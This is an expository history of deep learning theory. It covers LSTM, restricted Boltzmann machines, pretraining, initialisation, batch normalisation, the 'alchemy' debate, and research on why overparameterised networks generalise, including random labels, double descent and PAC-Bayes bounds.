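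Hochreiter compared the methods on sequences whose last symbol repeated the first. One standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of runs when the delay was four steps, and in none when it was ten. With a delay of 100 steps, ordinary backpropagation through time had not learned the task after five million sequences. The LSTM learned it in every run, after about 5,000 sequences on average, and handled delays of 1,000 steps on a related task. The tasks were artificial and suited a network designed to store information, but a calculation had explained a failure that experimenters had already seen and had led to a design that worked.

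### Restricted Boltzmann machines

Layered networks for speech and images had the same trouble with depth. *Greedy layer wise training of deep networks*, by Bengio's group, reported that networks with many hidden layers had generally done no better than those with one or two, and often worse. Few people had published this because it was a negative result. The group suspected that gradient descent from random weights got stuck near poor solutions. Under either explanation, better starting weights should help. In 2006, a model derived from the Boltzmann machine provided them.

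A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has one layer of visible units and one of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. Once the visible units are fixed, the hidden units no longer influence one another, so the machine can set them all in a single step:

P(h_j = 1 | v) = 1/(1 + e^(−(Σ_i w_ij v_i + a_j)))

where a_j is the bias of hidden unit j. The first phase of Boltzmann learning, with the data clamped, no longer requires annealing. The second, free-running phase remains slow.

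Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, was to leave the second phase almost at once. The machine starts from a training example, sets its hidden units, uses them to reconstruct the visible units, and sets the hidden units again. The weights then change by

Δw_ij = ε(⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_1)

where the brackets stand for how often the two units are on together, first with the data and then after one round of reconstruction. In 1985 Bounds had doubted that short annealing would do for large machines. Contrastive divergence abandoned equilibrium altogether.

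The original rule was gradient descent on the mismatch between the machine's distribution and the data. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved that the one-step rule, contrastive divergence, does not follow the gradient of any function, as Tieleman (2007) had already concluded in *Some investigations into energy-based models*. A simple rule with this property changes x by a small multiple of −y and y by the same multiple of x, which drives the point (x, y) around the origin without lasting progress. If this rule followed a gradient, the effect of y on the change in x would equal the effect of x on the change in y, but here the two effects have opposite signs. Sutskever and Tieleman also showed that contrastive divergence has a fixed point, where the average change is zero, and constructed an extra loss term that makes it cycle forever,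 though nobody would use such a term in practice.

Other results were more favourable under certain conditions. Yuille (2004), in *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences*, gave conditions under which the method reaches the best solution. Jiang, Wu and Wong (2016), in *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence with Annealed Learning Rate in Exponential Family*, proved that with a falling learning rate the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples, so a thousand times as many examples reduce it tenfold. Their proof covers exponential families, a standard class of statistical models, but an RBM no longer belongs to that class once one sums over its hidden units.

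The gap also appeared in practice. A restricted Boltzmann machine may assign high probability to patterns that look nothing like the data. One round of reconstruction from the data seldom reaches these patterns, so the mistake usually goes uncorrected. In *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, Tieleman therefore let the free-running phase continue from one weight change to the next instead of restarting it at the data. This worked better and took no longer. Schulz, Müller and Behnke (2010) still warned in *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning* that training with such approximations was not guaranteed to converge.

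### A bound for stacking layers

Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, used RBMs to build a deep network one layer at a time. They trained the first RBM on the data, then trained a second on the activity of the first one's hidden units, and so on. The resulting stack is a deep belief network. Its weights can also be the starting weights of an ordinary layered network, which backpropagation then adjusts for a task such as classification. The layer-by-layer training, which needs no labels, is called pretraining.

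They justified adding layers with an inequality. For a training example v,

ln p(v) ≥ Σ_h q(h|v)[ln p(h) + ln p(v|h)] + H(q)

where q(h|v) is the probability the first machine gives to the hidden pattern h when it sees v, and H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are. With only one machine, the two sides are equal. Now freeze its weights, so that q(h|v) and p(v|h) stay the same, and let a second machine learn a better p(h), one that makes the hidden patterns more probable. The right-hand side rises, and the left-hand side cannot be below it. If ln p(v) was −100 and the second machine raises the average of ln p(h) by 3, the new ln p(v) is at least −97.

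For this to work, the second machine must begin with the same p(h) as the first. It does if it starts as a copy of the first machine turned upside down, which requires the new hidden layer to have as many units as the original visible layer. Training must then raise the probability that the second machine assigns to its training data. In practice researchers chose the layer sizes freely, started new layers from random weights and trained them by contrastive divergence, which does not guarantee an improvement. From the third layer onwards, the bound no longer starts out equal to ln p(v), so ln p(v) can fall even while the bound rises. In their lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues state that the proof "only applies to unreal cases". The inequality also concerns the probability of generating the data, so it would not have guaranteed better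 classification even if everyone had followed its conditions.

### Speech recognition after 2006

Deep belief networks were soon good at recognising speech. In 2009 Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, applied them to TIMIT, the collection of American speech that Bengio had used in his thesis. They trained the networks on 462 speakers and tested them on 24 others. Each network took 11 successive slices of sound as input, taken 10 milliseconds apart, and estimated the probability of each of 183 states, three for each of 61 speech sounds. A standard HMM search turned these estimates into a sequence of sounds.

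| System | Error rate on speech sounds |
|---|---|
| HMM with context-dependent states | 27.3% |
| Recurrent network | 26.1% |
| Bayesian triphone HMM | 25.6% |
| Combination of different classifiers | 24.4% |
| Deep belief network | 23.0% |

The best network had four hidden layers of 2,048 units and a final one of 128, with nearly 14 million weights. It was the best of several on the test set, so its reported error is slightly too low. But the other four- and five-layer versions also had error rates below 24%, so choosing the best one does not explain the lead. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the error considerably, but adding layers beyond the fourth changed it little.

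The experiment could not show how much pretraining had contributed, because Mohamed and colleagues did not report results for the same networks trained from random weights. Their networks had other advantages over the recurrent network of the 1990s, including training on a graphics processor, which completed a pass of pretraining over the whole collection in about five minutes.

Deep networks kept their lead on harder speech. On recorded telephone conversations, researchers at Microsoft reduced the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% with a deep network trained on the same 309 hours as the conventional system. LeCun recalled in a conversation with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that within eighteen months of the first papers practically every speech recogniser on mobile phones used a neural network. He was one of the people promoting the method, and the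 speed of its adoption doesn't explain why it worked. Within a few years, neural networks had replaced the conventional systems that Bengio and others had failed to displace in the 1990s, though recognisers continued to use the HMM's search procedure with the new networks for a while.

### Why pretraining helped, and why it became unnecessary

In 2010 Dumitru Erhan, Bengio and colleagues published a long experimental study of pretraining. They concluded that it acted mainly as a regulariser, a constraint that improves generalisation. If pretraining merely helped gradient descent avoid poor solutions, its benefit should have been a lower training loss, but among networks with the same training loss, the pretrained ones did better on new examples. Pretraining also harmed networks with very small hidden layers, as one would expect if it restricts what a network can learn.

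Pretraining did not behave entirely like an ordinary regulariser, which matters less as data accumulates. Its benefit persisted even when the networks learned from a practically endless stream of distorted digits. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the early examples steer training into a region of weights that it never leaves. They had also been unable to train networks with five hidden layers properly without pretraining, so optimisation could still be part of the explanation.

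Xavier Glorot and Bengio showed in the same year that much of the difficulty came from the random starting weights. If each layer has n units and the signals are small enough for tanh to be nearly linear, going back one layer multiplies the variance of the error signal by n times the variance of a weight. Researchers usually drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes that product ⅓. After ten layers, the variance has fallen by a factor of 3¹⁰, about 59,000, and the typical size of the signal by a factor of 243. Glorot and Bengio proposed drawing the weights from an interval √3 times as wide, so that the product is 1 and the signal keeps its size. For layers of unequal size, they compromised between the forward and backward directions. Deep networks with these weights trained faster and reached better results, though pretraining still helped on some tasks.

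The other change was to the units. A rectified linear unit outputs its total input s if s is positive, and 0 otherwise:

f(s) = max(0, s)

A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so a path of ten active units with weights of 1 passes the error signal back undiminished. For negative inputs the slope is 0, and no signal passes back. Bengio later said in an interview that one of his biggest mistakes was thinking, "like everyone else in the 90s", that backpropagation needed smooth units and that units with a flat part would be very hard to train. His group tried rectifiers around 2010 because real neurons behave somewhat like them, and he was surprised that they worked much better than smooth units.

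In their 2011 paper on rectifiers, Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio mentioned the worry that zeros might block the error signal. To test this, they included a smoothed version, ln(1 + e^s), whose slope is never exactly 0. The smoothed units were no better overall. The signal can get through as long as some units are active for each example, and a unit that is off for one example may be on for the next. With large sets of labelled images, pretraining gave rectifier networks almost no further advantage.

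Bengio told David Beyer in *Machines that dream* that it was still unclear why rectifiers work as well as they do, and that theory often follows experiment in machine learning. Part of the answer came from the same calculation of variances. A rectifier blocks the signal about half the time, so starting weights designed for a linear response halve the signal's variance at every layer. After ten layers the typical signal is 32 times too small, and after thirty it is about 33,000 times too small. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft doubled the variance of the weights to compensate, and could then train a 30-layer network that had made no progress with Glorot and Bengio's weights.

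Meanwhile, networks without pretraining had started to win competitions. Schmidhuber, who took part in this move from unsupervised pretraining to purely supervised learning, devotes a section of his history *Deep Learning* (2020) to it. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and others in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland set a record on handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, graphics processors and many distorted copies of the training images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained an eight-layer network of rectifiers on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In the annual ImageNet competition, the correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they had left out pretraining for simplicity, although they expected it to help.

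By then the 2006 inequality explained very little. It had encouraged people to try deep networks, which worked, but the parts of the method it was meant to justify turned out to be unnecessary. The arithmetic of vanishing signals remained much more useful as an explanation, because the new starting weights and the new units both follow from it, at least in hindsight.

### Batch normalisation and its stated reason

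Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation in 2015. For every unit, it takes the total inputs s that the unit receives across the small batch of examples used in one training step, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

ŝ = (s − μ)/σ

Batch normalization turns inputs of 2, 4 and 6 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Two learned numbers then rescale and shift the result, so that training can set a different range. With batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image network in one fourteenth of the training steps.

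Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to a reduction in internal covariate shift. While a layer learns, the layers below it also change, so the distribution of its inputs keeps shifting. They argued that this slows training and that batch normalisation helps by holding the mean and variance of those inputs steady. The idea was sensible, and many textbooks and courses repeated it.

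In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They added random noise after each normalisation, with a mean and variance that changed at every step, so the layers above received inputs that shifted more than in a network without normalisation. The noisy networks trained almost as well as those with normalisation alone and better than those without it. They also measured the shift more directly, by how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers below it are updated. Batch normalisation often failed to reduce this shift and sometimes increased it, so steady inputs did not explain why it worked.

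"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) proposes that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the slope at one point is a better guide to the slope a step away. The paper reports measurements of this effect in real networks and proves a version of it for a single normalised layer. Other ways of normalising that do not keep the distribution of layer inputs steady had similar benefits.

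Doubling all the weights leading into a normalised unit also doubles s, μ and σ, so ŝ stays the same and the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Doubling the vector's length halves the slope of the loss, and a change of a given size then turns the vector only half as far. A step with the same learning rate therefore turns it a quarter as far. Steps that are too large lengthen the vector, which reduces how far later steps turn it.

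Researchers have not yet settled how much each effect contributes. The edge-of-stability experiments make a simple explanation based on smoothness less convincing, because a network's sharpness tends to rise until it reaches the limit set by the learning rate. Normalisation is also not essential, since in 2019 Hongyi Zhang and colleagues trained very deep image networks without it by choosing the starting weights carefully.

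### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017, a few months before those tests, Ali Rahimi of Google gave a speech at NIPS, the field's main conference, where he and Benjamin Recht were receiving an award for a 2007 paper. He said that machine learning had become alchemy, and used batch normalisation as an example. He complained that people explained the method by internal covariate shift without a theorem or an experiment to support it, or even a clear definition of the term. He granted that alchemists had made advances in metallurgy, glass and dyes, but he wanted systems that affect health care or public debate to rest on firmer knowledge.

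LeCun answered within days. Calling the field alchemy was insulting and wrong, LeCun wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. Understanding was a good thing, but in the history of technology the invention had almost always come before the theory, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He gave five examples:

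| Invention | Theory that followed, for LeCun | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and telescope | Optics | Spectacles came long before a good theory of lenses, but Kepler published on optics in 1604, before the telescope (1608), and explained the telescope in 1611 |
| Steam engine | Thermodynamics | Newcomen's engine dates from 1712, Carnot's theory from 1824 |
| Aeroplane | Aerodynamics | Cayley described lift and drag in 1809; the modern theory of wings took shape mostly after the first flight in 1903 |
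| Radio and data communication | Information theory | Shannon's theory dates from 1948, but Maxwell's theory implied radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone had produced them |
| Computer | Computer science | Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before the first electronic computers |

Only the steam engine fits without qualification. It also shows what a theory can add after the machine already works. An engine that takes in heat at 100 °C and gives it off at 30 °C can turn at most 19% of the heat into work, however good its valves are. Engineers who know the formula will therefore try to raise the temperature at which the engine takes in heat.

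The comparison with the aeroplane holds in part. The Wright brothers lacked a full theory, but they tested their assumptions one at a time instead of guessing. When their glider produced less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and measured about two hundred model wings. This is close to what Rahimi wanted. He had asked for an experiment as well as a theorem, and Santurkar's group supplied both.

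LeCun also argued that the demand for guarantees had led the field to abandon neural networks for years in favour of convex methods that people could analyse, even though the networks worked well in many situations. Researchers did distrust non-convex losses, as he and others had recalled before, but this was hardly the only cause. HMMs handled continuous speech better, computers were slow, and networks with many layers often did worse than shallow ones.

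LeCun's list also includes only inventions that succeeded. Alchemists worked for centuries without a sound theory, and chemists later explained why none of their recipes had produced gold. In LeCun's own field, the LSTM does not fit his rule, since Hochreiter had worked out mathematically why recurrent networks failed to retain information before he and Schmidhuber built the LSTM to solve that problem.

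## Networks with more weights than examples

The best-known guarantees in machine learning concern generalisation, but they are vacuous for many successful networks. Statisticians had long taught that a model with more adjustable numbers than data points will fit the noise in its data and fail on new data. Bengio's vowel networks, with tens of thousands of weights and 72 training examples, had already done better than that teaching predicted, on a small scale. By the 2010s, overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their training examples exactly, were normal in image recognition.

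### From counting functions to VC dimension

The simplest generalisation bound comes from counting. Suppose a learner chooses among K functions and finds one that gets all m training examples right. A function whose true error rate is above ε has a chance of less than (1 − ε)^m, and so less than e^(−εm), of doing this by luck. The chance that at least one bad function among the K does so is at most Ke^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

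m ≥ [ln K + ln(1/δ)]/ε

If a computer stores each of a network's W weights in b bits, K is at most 2^(bW), so ln K is at most about 0.69bW. The number of examples then grows in proportion to W/ε.

If the weights can take any value, K is infinite, but the network can still label m given inputs in only a limited number of ways. The VC dimension, the largest number of inputs it can label in every way, measures this limit. A threshold unit with two inputs divides the plane with a straight line. It can label three points in all eight ways, provided they do not lie on one line, but no four points in all sixteen. For the corners of a square, exclusive-or is one of the labellings it misses. Its VC dimension is therefore 3. With many more examples than the VC dimension d, a good fit is unlikely to be luck. The standard bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, has the form

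error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √{(c/m)[d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ)]}

where c is a constant.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this theory to networks of threshold units and obtained the bound that Bengio's thesis cites. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they suggested about W/ε training examples for a network with W weights and a target error of ε. A network with 10,000 weights and a target error of 10% would need about 100,000. The proof requires (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) examples for N units, or about 33 million if this network has 100 units, but they were sure that the constant 32 was too high. Experience gave the simpler estimate some support. The engineer Bernard Widrow recommended ten examples per weight, which matches the estimate at a 10% error, and this seemed to work fairly well.

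Baum and Haussler proved a partial converse for networks with one hidden layer and W weights. Any learning method with fewer than roughly W/ε examples will sometimes miss the target error ε on some distributions of inputs. This rules out a much better guarantee for all distributions, but it does not imply that handwriting or speech is one of these distributions.

### LeCun's digit network

In the same year LeCun's group at AT&T trained networks to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. The group wrote in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to generalise correctly. They therefore connected each unit in the first hidden layer to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and gave the 576 units that detected the same feature a single shared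 set of 26 weights. This extended the time-delay network's principle to two dimensions. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free weights. The group had obtained it by pruning an earlier design with about four times as many free weights.

| Network | Free weights | Training digits | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 9,760 | 7,291 | 0.14% | 5.0% |
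| Pruned design | 2,578 | 9,840 | 1.1% | 3.4% |

By Baum and Haussler's rule, the error one can expect to guarantee is about W/m. This is 26% for the pruned network and 134% for the earlier one, a vacuous bound because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Both networks had far lower error rates when tested. Comparing them only weakly supports the group's belief that fewer weights are better, because their training sets differed and the pruned network's test included 700 easy printed digits. All its mistakes were on handwritten digits, where its error rate was about 4.6%, barely below the earlier network's 5.0%.

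### Doubts in the 1990s

After refereeing for the field's main conference, the statistician Leo Breiman asked in *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (1995) why heavily parameterised neural networks do not overfit their data, and what their effective number of parameters is. He had heard conflicting stories about both. Breiman was not promoting neural networks, and he noted in the same essay that a crude run of CART, a decision-tree method he had helped to invent, reached 96% accuracy on images of healthy and diseased bones, where a network had reached 95%.

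In 1996 Steve Lawrence, Lee Giles and Ah Chung Tsoi trained networks on data generated by another network, so they knew what size was sufficient. Networks larger than this sometimes had lower error on both the training set and new examples. On a face-recognition task, a network with many more weights than training images also generalised better than smaller ones. The researchers limited the number of training steps, and no network reached the best possible solution, so the larger networks may have done better partly because they were easier to train.

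Peter Bartlett offered an explanation the same year in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important ...* (Bartlett, 1996). He observed that networks often succeed with considerably fewer training examples than weights, so bounds based on VC dimension seemed loose. He proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. Replacing a hidden unit with two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, shows why this might work. The network has more weights but computes the same function, and the sum of the magnitudes of the weights into the next unit is unchanged.

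Suppose this sum is at most A for every unit in a network with l layers and n inputs. The gap between the error on new examples and a strict count of training errors, which includes answers that are correct only by a small margin, then shrinks roughly as

(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) · √[(ln n)/m]

The bound has no term for the number of hidden units. It supported stopping training early and shrinking the weights at every step, as Hinton had done with the family trees, both of which keep weights small. But its numerical value was no more useful than that of the VC bound. With one hidden layer (l = 2), 256 inputs, A = 10 and the unknown constant c set to 1, it takes about 550 million examples to bring the gap down to 10%.

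### Random labels

For the next twenty years, researchers could still hope that a better measure of simplicity would show that trained networks were simple. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues tested what such a measure would have to achieve. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with one drawn at random, so that nothing in the pictures could help to predict a new picture's label. They then trained several standard networks on these random labels with the same training settings as before.

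| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three fully connected layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One fully connected layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

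All four networks fitted the training set perfectly with true labels and almost as well with random labels, though training on random labels reduced their accuracy on new images to chance. Fitting the random labels took a little longer to begin but then went quickly. The networks could also memorise images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95% of a set of random labels.

These results rule out any useful bound that depends only on the network and the training method, not on the labels. Such a bound gives the same gap for both columns of test accuracy, and a gap large enough to hold for random labels is too large to be informative for real ones. For example, one classical bound for two-way labels adds to the training error a term from 0 to 1 that measures how well the network can match random labels. If the network can match them perfectly, the term is 1 and the bound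 on test error is at least 100%.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the classical account cannot be rescued by assuming that gradient descent in practice uses only a simple part of what the network can represent. If the functions that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would always be small. A network trained on random labels must have high test error, so its training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero.

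The usual precautions against overfitting did not explain the good results either. The Inception network reached 89.1% test accuracy with randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights, and still reached 85.8% with neither. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such regularisation may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

Researchers already knew that networks could represent arbitrary labellings. Baum and Haussler had shown how to build a small network that fits any labels on random inputs. Zhang's group gave a simple construction with 2m + n weights for m examples of n numbers each, or about 103,000 for CIFAR-10. Their new finding was that ordinary training finds such solutions without difficulty, and that the same procedure finds good ones when the labels make sense. The results also bear on LeCun's belief in designing a network for its task. The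 best convolutional network was 33 percentage points more accurate than the larger fully connected one with almost the same number of weights, so the design helped a great deal, but not by reducing the number of weights.

### A limit on uniform bounds

After 2016, theorists tried to narrow the set of functions to those that training reaches on a particular kind of data. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter reported that many of the resulting error bounds grew as the training set grew, while the real error fell. They also constructed a case in which no bound of this type can show that the error is small.

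Each of their inputs has a signal, which reveals the label, and D further numbers of pure noise. A linear classifier learns by adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its label. It classifies an example correctly when the example's score is positive. With the scaling they chose, the signal adds 4 to the score of every example. The noise of a training example adds another 32, because the weights contain a copy of it. The weights contain no copy of a new example's noise. With 100 training examples and 100,000 noise numbers, that noise changes the score by only about 1 in either direction, so the score stays near 4 and the classifier is almost always right.

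Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a training set exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the original classifier gives each altered example a score of about 4 − 32 = −28, so it gets all of them wrong. A uniform bound has to cover the gap between training and test error for every classifier in its set, on nearly every training set. Here it must allow a gap of nearly 100%, even if its set contains only classifiers that the learning method produces and that generalise well.

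Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units. Their result shows that a classifier can contain a large amount of memorised noise that almost never affects its answers. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bounds, or a bound on a simpler network used in place of the trained one.

### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model gains parameters. The error first falls because the model can represent more of the pattern, then rises because the model fits noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve beyond the point where the model fits every training example. They found a pattern they called double descent, in which the error peaked around that point and then fell again, often below its earlier minimum.

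Least squares can reproduce the peak with only two training examples. Suppose the true value is always 1, but noisy measurements give 1 and 1.2. The first feature is 1 for every input. The other two features are irrelevant. For the two examples, the second feature is 1 and 1.1, and the third is 0 and 1. A new input has the features 1, 0.5 and 0. If several solutions fit the examples exactly, the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

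| Features used | Weights | Fits both examples exactly | Prediction for the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | No | 1.10 |
| 2 | −1, 2 | Yes | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.49, 0.51, 0.15 | Yes | 0.75 |

With two features, only one pair of weights fits. A difference of 0.1 in the second feature has to account for a difference of 0.2 in the measurements, which requires large weights of opposite sign. With the third feature, other weights also fit the same noise, and the smallest of them cause much less error on new examples. One feature is still best in this example, but whether the second descent goes lower than the first depends on the problem.

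For a network that classifies into ten categories, the peak comes at roughly ten weights per training example. One of Belkin's networks, trained on 4,000 handwritten digits, reached it near 40,000 weights. Later in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the peak in modern image networks, most clearly when they deliberately mislabeled some of the training examples. Near the peak, adding training examples could make a network worse.

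Belkin told Communications of the ACM that people had been somewhat aware of the two regimes, but that common practices such as stopping training early mix them up. Physicists, including Manfred Opper, had found the peak in simple models around 1990. Andrea Montanari of Stanford said in the same article that theorists most valued the discovery that the effect also occurs outside neural networks. They could therefore study it in linear models, which include networks in the neural tangent kernel limit.

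### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Philip Long and two colleagues asked in 2019 when a linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. They called this benign overfitting and proved that it requires many weak, unimportant directions in the data.

Suppose a few strong features carry the pattern and D weak ones vary independently. To fit the noise in one label, the shortest solution adds a small multiple of that example's own weak features. A new input has different weak features, which barely overlap with these. With m training examples and noise of size σ, the combined effect on a new prediction is about

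σ√(m/D)

With 100 examples, this is a tenth of the noise in a single label if there are 10,000 weak features, and half if there are 400.

Fitting noisy labels does more harm in practical networks. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels in CIFAR-10, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. Neil Mallinar and colleagues later proposed the term "tempered" for overfitting that does some harm but not a catastrophic amount. The linear theory shows that a model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well, but it assumes that the features are given in advance, whereas a network learns them.

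### Bounds below 100%

The counting argument can give each function h its own probability P(h), chosen before seeing the data and larger for simpler functions. The term ln K then becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is 693 for a function that takes 1,000 bits to write down. If that function fits 50,000 examples, its error on new ones is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories take about 166,000 bits to write down. For a function that reproduces them, the bound is about 230%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The bound is therefore useful for a simple solution but not for a memorised one, even though both can come from the same network.

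PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, apply this idea to distributions over weights. P is a distribution chosen before training, and Q is one that training produces. The average error of networks drawn from Q satisfies

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/(2m)}

where KL measures how far Q has moved from P. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, Q can be broad and the KL term small.

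In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied this approach to a network with about 471,000 weights, trained on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After training the network in the ordinary way, they searched for the Q that gave the best bound. KL was 5,144 and the training error was 2.8%, so the formula above bounds the test error at about 24%. A sharper version gave 16.1%. The randomised network's actual test error was 3.4%. With random labels, which no network can predict better than chance on new images, KL rose to about 201,000 and the bound was vacuous. John Langford and Rich Caruana had used a similar method in 2002, but only for very small networks.

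Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to language models in 2023. They trained a model the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in a restricted form that compresses well. They could then guarantee an average loss of at most about 12 bits per token (a word or part of a word) on new text. Guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, and an ordinarily trained model of this size has a loss of between 4 and 5. In 2024 the group obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed models with up to 70 billion weights.

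These bounds are still loose, and most of them apply to a randomised or compressed version of the network. Dziugaite told Communications of the ACM that a test set measures the error rate more precisely but does not explain it. Her own bound partly explains it by identifying a property that differs between the network that learned and the one that memorised. The bound does not explain why training arrives at solutions with that property.

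### The optimiser or the architecture

Many theorists have looked for the explanation in gradient descent. Suppose a linear model has to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights do, including (5, 0) and (−5, 5). Starting from zero, gradient descent can move only along the direction of the input, (1, 2), so it ends at the weights (1, 2), which are the shortest solution, even though nobody added a penalty for longer ones.

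A shorter solution does not always generalise better, however. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model of this kind to handwritten digits, with and without preprocessing the images. Preprocessing increased the length of the solution from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. It is also harder to say what, if anything, gradient descent minimises in deep networks. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that attempts to formally characterise a bias towards particular solutions had failed, and that no such bias might exist.

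Other explanations focused on the fact that most training computes each step from a random sample of the examples. According to a report in Communications of the ACM, Tomaso Poggio of MIT found it almost magical that this noisy method reaches solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. But in 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained image networks on the whole training set at every step and, with some added regularisation, matched the usual accuracy. Naftali Tishby had proposed that networks generalise because they discard irrelevant information about their inputs late in training. Saxe and others then found networks that generalised well without this late phase.

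The alternative is that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so almost any method of finding one would work. One can test this by guess and check, drawing weights at random until a setting fits the training data. The experiments have to be tiny, because if random networks label examples of two kinds at chance, it takes about a million draws to find one that labels 20 examples correctly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reviews two such studies with conflicting results. Ping-yeh Chiang's group found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with wider networks. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein identified confounding factors in those experiments and found that guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent, especially for wide networks.

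Alexander and colleagues answered the question exactly for a simplified problem: reconstructing a table of numbers with a simple structure from fewer measurements than the table has entries. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the training data. In a linear network with one hidden layer, this happens because each entry is a sum of many random products. With enough hidden units, the entries become almost independent, so fitting the measured entries provides no information about the rest. Gradient descent does well on the same problem.

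Depth had the opposite effect. With linear units and suitably normalised weights, guess and check became perfect as the number of layers grew. A product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant pattern, so even a random deep linear network is simple.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for rectified linear units, which the theorem about width does not cover. They considered weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the data. If a small network can explain the data, a larger one can contain it in an enormous number of ways, because the weights of its spare units have a lot of freedom. Networks that fit the data but generalise badly occupy much less of the space. Up to constants and logarithms, the error is at most

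(small width × small depth × large width × large depth)/m

For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The guarantee weakens as the large network gets wider, so it is compatible with the result of Alexander and colleagues. If some labels are wrong, the bound on the error is roughly the share of wrong labels times the large network's width. At a width of 1,000, the bound is therefore vacuous unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

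So the architecture alone can favor simple solutions, but in some cases it does not, and the preference has to come from gradient descent. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in a network of practical size, and guess and check is far too slow to do it.

### Whether the old theory was enough

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models do not require rethinking generalisation, because they also occur in simpler models and older theory explains them. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, which lets a model represent almost anything but favours simple solutions among those that fit the data. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each term that rises with its power. It fits a simple pattern smoothly but can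 also fit pure noise if the data contain nothing else.

Wilson is mathematically right on an important point. A bound that depends on the complexity of each individual function is compatible with the random-label experiment, and the tools needed to derive one existed by the end of the 1990s. Baum and Haussler cited a 1987 paper called *Occam's Razor*, which linked learning to finding short descriptions. Researchers who thought the VC bound ruled out large networks were relying on the wrong part of the available theory.

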